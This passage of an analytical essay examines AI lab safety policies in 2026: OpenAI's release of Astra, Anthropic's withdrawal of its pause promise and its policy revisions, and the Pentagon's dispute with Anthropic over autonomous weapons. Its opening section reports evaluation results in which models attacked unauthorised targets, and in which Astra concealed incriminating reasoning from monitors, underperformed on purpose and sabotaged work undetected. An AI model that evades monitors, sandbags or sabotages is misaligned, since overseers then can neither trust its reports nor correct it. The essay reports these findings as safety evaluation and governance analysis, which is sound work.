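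OpenAI also reran the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its normal safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had modelled the test on a failure it already knew about. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations do not show how often this would happen in real use, and OpenAI may still be right that Astra respects explicit limits better in most situations. But the result counts against treating Astra as safer in all respects.

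OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, shows a further weakness. OpenAI relies on monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these conditions were artificial.

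The finding also makes one of OpenAI's favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of that difference could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the problem, but it alone decided whether a Critical model with weaker monitoring was safe enough to release.

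OpenAI had meanwhile reorganised the staff who assess such risks. In 2023 it had made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for running evaluations and reporting monthly to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The 2025 framework no longer gave the team a role. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as streamlining before its share offering.

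OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both accounts describe specialists working on separate subjects, so the dispute is mainly about whether they still form a team.

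OpenAI still noticed Astra's hacking ability about a week after the reorganisation, but a divided structure is more likely to miss dangers that span several subjects. Astra posed such a danger because its hacking ability made monitoring more important, while its control over its written reasoning made monitoring less reliable. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, Jain would have to make sure someone considered the two together.

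## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its own. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, about six months before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. Anthropic announced the change publicly, before any model had forced it to pause, and the policy had always allowed amendments, so the withdrawal was a revision of the policy rather than a deviation from it. It still surprised many people who had taken the promise as binding.

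### The promise and its escape clause

The RSP was an if-then commitment built on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would need ASL-3, with strong filters against misuse and better protection against theft. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels would require.

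Anthropic's central commitment in 2023, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the promise was withdrawn, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

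The promise also had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes two versions of it. Williams and Freund wrote the analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its models would add little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

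The 2023 clause required something close to a disaster, whereas the 2024 clause required only a dangerous rival at about the same level, which a close race could easily produce. Anthropic's changelog does not list this change among the notable ones for the 2024 version.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, the industry recommendations call for security that could probably stop a foreign state from stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects and closer monitoring, but not that level of security. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from looser requirements and tightens them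 if rivals are careful or far behind.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of public document. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security and other safety work. The company grades its own progress on these goals and says they are not "hard commitments". It kept the safeguards already in place, including ASL-3.

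Version 3.0 also removed the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised to make a case, at that threshold, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company has since made four smaller updates. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

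### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's staff had defended the pause as a firm commitment. When a critic complained that the RSP was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast.

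Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals were less careful. He never saw the RSP as a promise to pause alone, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

The policy's text supports Karnofsky's view that Anthropic had the right to revise it. But Anthropic's employees had encouraged people to rely on the promise, and Williams and Freund also fault the company for not correcting the impression that the promise was reliable. The timing follows the pattern Kydland and Prescott described. Anthropic gained goodwill when it made the promise and withdrew the promise before carrying out a pause.

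Habryka and Mowshowitz nevertheless think that Anthropic was right to abandon the policy. Habryka calls it unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims, and Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic withdraw it openly than break it quietly just before a release. They argue that Anthropic should still lose trust, even if breaking the promise was the best choice left. These views are consistent, because if a company can withdraw one promise without losing trust, people have little reason to believe its next one.

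### Whether a lone pause reduces risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the withdrawal by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. That is hard to dispute, but one developer's restraint can still reduce the danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company stops. The pause would increase the overall risk only if it made the other four more dangerous, in this example by raising the chance for each from 2% to above about 2.5%.

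The example fits accidents better than misuse, since a terrorist can try another company's model if the first one refuses. It also shows how much depends on the rest of Anthropic's argument, because a fairly small change in rivals' behaviour would cancel the benefit of a lone pause.

Anthropic expects such a change because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alert people to the danger, because a developer may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. If it paused in between, people would think it was raising a false alarm.

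Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports this last point. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

Williams and Freund are more hopeful about a pause. They think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted the collective action that the company says it wants. Mowshowitz argues that by endorsing the logic of a race, Anthropic makes others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund share this worry, since many companies modelled their policies on the RSP.

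OpenAI's delay of Astra later that year complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI acted on its threshold even though Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise, and it remained among the leading developers after a delay of weeks. However, Karnofsky was mainly worried about pauses that could last years. The research organisation RAND says security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company that promised to wait for it might never restart. Anthropic's argument is therefore strong against an open-ended pause but much weaker against a pause of a few weeks or months to fix a known gap, and version 3.0 dropped the general promise that covered both.

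The argument also assumes that a company that pauses is more careful than those that would overtake it, which any developer can believe about itself. Williams and Freund add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation than it was. Karnofsky answers that sufficient regulation did not look likely. That explains why Anthropic would not wait for regulation, but it does not excuse the company from trying to bring it about.

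### Whether a costly threshold distorts judgement

Another argument for the change is that a promise to pause can discourage honest assessment, because staff have a reason to conclude that no model has crossed a threshold if declaring it crossed would force their company to stop. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic, although he doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions.

The pressure could have influenced a judgement Anthropic made two weeks before version 3.0. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level research threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

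The pressure is real, but it comes with any safety limit that can stop work. NASA's managers had the same reason to read the O-ring evidence generously. An organisation can respond by making an honest answer less disruptive, or by giving the decision to someone who wouldn't bear the consequences of stopping. Anthropic mostly did the first. As Williams and Freund point out, it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances.

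Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would either have fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer its decision to drop the promise openly and add new forms of transparency. They particularly value the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

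They never thought a real pause was likely, so they believe less was lost than other critics do. But they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they think the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies react.

Anthropic could also have promised something narrower, such as a pause of fixed length. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments it could have made regardless of what its rivals did, including minimum spending on its safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

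### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from drift by checking whether changes to a safety policy follow new safety information or competitive events. They expect drift to make procedures more permissive and entrench provisions about rivals, and learning to qualify or strengthen the thresholds for dangerous abilities. Eight changes from Anthropic's public changelog give some idea of how the test works.

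| Date and version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Time limit for a new full assessment of a model's abilities rises from three months to six | Looser | Frequent deadlines crowded out more thorough testing |
| October 2024 (2.0) | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | Tighter | Progress could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess new risks |
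| March 2025 (2.1) | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it reaches the current one | Looser | Dangerous abilities do not come grouped in separate levels |
| May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | The relevant dangers depend little on theft by insiders |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Anthropic withdraws the promise to pause | Looser | A lone pause could leave less careful developers in the lead |
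| February 2026 (3.0) | Risk Reports and a public roadmap | Tighter | More transparency and accountability |
| April 2026 (3.2) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given |
| July 2026 (3.4) | AI-driven acceleration does not meet the research threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | Probably looser | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

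Anthropic extended the time limit after finishing its latest assessments three days late. In a 2024 review, it disclosed the delay and three other possible shortfalls, including tests that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. A company that extends a deadline it has just missed may have learned that the deadline was too tight, or it may be changing the rule to fit its own lapse. Anthropic's explanation that rushed tests are worse tests is plausible, but the longer limit also suited the company.

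The change of May 2025 is harder to classify. The previous version of the ASL-3 standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the model's safeguards is more likely to cause this than theft. This reasoning is coherent, but the changelog cites no new finding about insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3, and so had to meet the standard, later the same month.

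Two other changes had similar timing. About two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests. Hubinger had defended the original policy partly by citing its promise that, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, it would set conditions for halting after that level. Anthropic later removed the entry-level research threshold, two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had reached it.

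Barkett and colleagues' test has no category for a rule that is loosened just before it would apply. Time inconsistency would produce this pattern even if no rival had acted. Honest correction would too, because people often examine a rule closely only when they have to apply it. Anthropic's case would be stronger if some rules had become stricter just before they applied. The changes in the table that tightened the policy concern disclosure, review and a threshold that was still distant, and none made an imminent release much harder. Anthropic did activate ASL-3 as a precaution, without waiting for proof that the danger was real, which counts in its favour.

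Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withdrawing the pause, which looks like drift, but no single move by a rival seems to have caused the withdrawal. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year. The policy's treatment of rivals fits the prediction of entrenchment better. Anthropic cited careless rivals to justify an emergency exception in 2023 and a much broader one in 2024, and by 2026 they were the reason for the policy's whole structure.

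Eight changes are too few to settle the matter. If each were equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy, five or more of the eight would loosen it 36% of the time. Timing is also weak evidence because rivals release models so often. If they released an important model once a month on average, at random intervals, about 63% of all dates would fall within 30 days after a release. Roughly four of the six versions in the table would then follow a release that closely even if none were related to one. A better study would cover every revision at several companies and have people who don't know the dates judge whether each change loosens or tightens the policy.

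### Who can change the policy and how staff report breaches

Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments to it. The board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission, and it elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

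The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, approves decisions to train or release models, and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. An officer facing a deadline could therefore both interpret a rule loosely and propose removing it, though the board would have to approve the removal.

In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to have any Risk Report reviewed by outsiders. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. The Trust and the board must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other developers' models already pose. This matters because competitive pressure makes that argument the most tempting one. Mowshowitz has little faith in the Trust, given its membership and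 Anthropic's past actions.

Staff can report a suspected breach under their own name or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the reporter from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional. The process lets employees object but does not give them stop authority.

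Employees can object only to what they know about. Anthropic used to share its full Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Since July 2026, it has been required to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others receive a version with minimal redactions. The company says it needs to protect highly sensitive information as it grows. That is reasonable for a company targeted by spies, but fewer people can now check the complete argument.

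### What still binds Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's commitments apply whatever its rivals do. It must publish Risk Reports, maintain a roadmap and, about once a year, commission an outside check of its procedures. The most important substantive commitment is to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. Even here, Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet the commitment.

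Anthropic's commitments to delay a model depend on the competition. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Promise to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | To match or exceed their level of risk reduction | Yes |
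| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A less careful rival is close behind or ahead | To explain the risk and its reasons for proceeding | No |

Anthropic considers the last situation likely, and it is the one where the company would have lost the most by promising to pause. The other promises also require clear or strong evidence about rivals before they apply, so Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is unsure how far ahead it is or how careful the others are. OpenAI's clause on rivals has the opposite default, since OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it relaxes anything. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic knows too little about other companies' models and safeguards, and that a promise triggered by uncertainty could force a damaging pause that nobody thought wise.

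Mowshowitz concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". This is too strong for the reporting duties and ASL-3, but it is nearly true of pausing in a tight race.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of the roadmap's goals in October 2026, almost three months early, though it had been only moderately confident of success. The goal was to build an internal method for defeating its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic graded the result itself, and the goal did not require it to hold back a model.

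### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the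 company's expected progress.

At this point, the old policy would have required safeguards that Anthropic thought it could not build alone, and the company might have had to pause. The new policy required no automatic pause, and Anthropic declared the threshold met. This is what we would expect if Anthropic's argument about honesty is right, but it is weak evidence because the company was about to sell shares to the public and could have faced legal trouble for misleading investors.

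On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the move as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and make their behaviour more reliable, and it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

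Anthropic had now delayed a model, nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. That supports Karnofsky's view that a company can pause without having committed to it. Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would release its models almost regardless of its safeguards, and had promised to admit his mistake if an extended pause ever set the company back significantly. Six weeks is short by that standard. It is also unclear how much the delay set Anthropic back. Nolan reports that its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed but doesn't measure lost sales or research time. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

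Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay followed months of criticism, including protests outside Anthropic's headquarters and a statement from a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Concern for its reputation may have helped bring about the kind of pause that the written promise was supposed to secure. But nobody could have relied on this delay in advance, and Anthropic alone will decide when it has made enough progress to end it.

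In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wants a law that would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. A fixed wait is easier to check than a promise to pause until risks are acceptable, because an auditor needs only two dates and an agreed definition of "significantly more powerful". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains no such wait, so the company could end the trial without amending the policy.

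## Limits on autonomous weapons: the Pentagon's review rule and its dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because of its rivals. In the same week of February 2026, the US military, a customer, gave Anthropic three days to drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused. The military already had its own rule for autonomous weapons, which states in advance when officials may waive part of it.

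### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a particular group of ships, attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

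Designers of both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commander can exercise this judgment beforehand, by assessing the surroundings and deciding to send out a weapon that then chooses its targets on its own. As War on the Rocks points out, the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

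Its main safeguard is a requirement that three senior officials approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and that three approve it again before fielding, or putting it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

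Before development, the officials check the design and the plans. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intends, and must break off the attack or request further input if it cannot. Before fielding, they check for completed work, including tests under realistic conditions, operator training and a legal review. The developers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. An approval does not carry over to a version with substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, much as Waymo's approvals cover only one software configuration in one operating area.

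Some weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment and an operator can stop them;
- weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

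The exemptions cover situations where a person may be too slow to approve each shot but can still halt the weapon, and where a mistake is less likely to kill someone. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for human judgement and testing.

### The waiver for urgent military need

The directive includes a waiver process for when war puts the senior review under pressure. "In cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them, but these officials cannot grant the waiver themselves. Anthropic, by contrast, could relax its own restrictions under the escape clauses in its early safety policies.

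The deputy secretary may waive only the review by senior officials. The directive does not list its requirements for human judgement, rigorous testing and legal review among those that can be waived, so a weapon exempted from the senior officials' review should still be tested.

The separation is less complete in practice. Senior officials use the review to verify that the testing and legal work has been adequate, and when the review is waived, that job falls largely to the military service that wants the weapon. The directive also doesn't define "urgent military need", set an end date for a waiver, or require a written reason or a compensating control.

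Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". That is a reasonable description of a waiver with no time limit, but it is too harsh if it means there should be no waiver, because a commander under attack might then ignore the whole rule.

People outside the department cannot tell how well the arrangement works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. This could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had granted waivers. Congress has since required annual reports, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

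### Pressure on the directive in 2026

The 2023 text seems to have still been in force in July 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated it as the current rule. The secretary of defense must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. This requirement makes it harder to revise the rule quietly, but it does not give Congress a veto.

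The department could also weaken the directive without changing its text. In June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). That autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the department has already set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon's budget request would also cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. That cut could matter more than a looser waiver, because a waiver leaves the testing requirement in force, and checking that testing takes staff.

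In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review into law. The bill would also require ways for people to intervene in or stop an attack, and a database of failures and near misses. If Congress passes the bill, the department could no longer abolish the review by reissuing its own directive.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements and notes which facts both sides accepted. Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for the military, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but the policy had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

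These limits existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use. The department accepted the limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

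Relations worsened over the military's use of Claude in an operation. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned that use, and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, later cited the questioning as a reason for distrust. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to how Claude had been used.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make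 it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei (2026) publicly refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one was based on Anthropic being a security risk and the other on Claude being essential to security. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the new contract language the department had sent made "virtually no progress" on the two limits.

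At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first applied to an American company.

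The justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
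|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government's appeal against the March order on hold, as of August | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

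The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April order undid the March one, but the two orders concerned separate designations.

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

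That worry has some basis, because testing may miss behaviour that a developer has hidden. But it applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. That left the government with only the claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this claim, since officials had kept negotiating and later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

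The appeals court deferred more to the department. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. In April, the court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

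Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by that month.

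### The case for each side

Anthropic argued that a supplier should be able to refuse uses its product is not ready for. A developer sees its model fail in training and testing, so it may know about weaknesses that a customer would discover only in combat. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted. Anthropic did not publish a level of reliability at which it would drop the limit, so the department could not know when the objection would end.

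The argument from expertise is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine separate purchased records into a detailed picture of a person's life. That may well be true, but an AI developer has no special authority to decide how the law should change.

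The case for the government's position is that voters can replace a president but not a contractor's chief executive, and that a military would find it hard to plan if each supplier imposed its own conditions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

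As a practical example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the policy would have given Anthropic a role in operations whenever the military urgently needed an exception. Under Directive 3000.09, urgent requests go to a deputy secretary who answers to an elected president. A company executive is not accountable in that way and might not be reachable in time.

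However, "all lawful uses" is a looser limit than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its review. The department wrote the directive, can revise it and can waive the review. If Anthropic had accepted the new terms, the main restriction on putting Claude in such a weapon would have been a policy that the department itself controlled.

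The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have constrained it little in the short term. The department may still have worried about the precedent for other suppliers, and Anthropic had reason to prefer a written limit to an intention that a later secretary could abandon.

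Both arguments are compatible with a simple solution: Anthropic declines the terms and the department buys from someone else. Amodei had offered this, and Lin stressed that nobody disputed the department's right to choose its supplier. The government's argument about democratic control supports that choice, but it does not justify making a company that produces aircraft parts stop using Claude for its accounting.

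### The terms other laboratories accepted

The department had also awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. His January order applied to all AI contracts, so any laboratory that signed a new one afterwards would have faced the same demand for "any lawful use".

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's terms. A technical safeguard could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract did, because software can block a request, whereas Anthropic could not tell whether the department was keeping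 to the contract's limits. Its effect depends on who controls the software and whether the customer can have it switched off.

Outsiders have struggled to compare the companies' terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. When only the company and the military can read a limit, they can more easily drop it without the public noticing.

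### What the refusal required and what it cost

Anthropic had put its limits in writing before anyone wanted to cross them, so in February it was defending terms the department had already accepted. The department therefore had to explain why it could no longer tolerate them. Lin relied on this history when she concluded that the contract terms alone had not caused the punishment.

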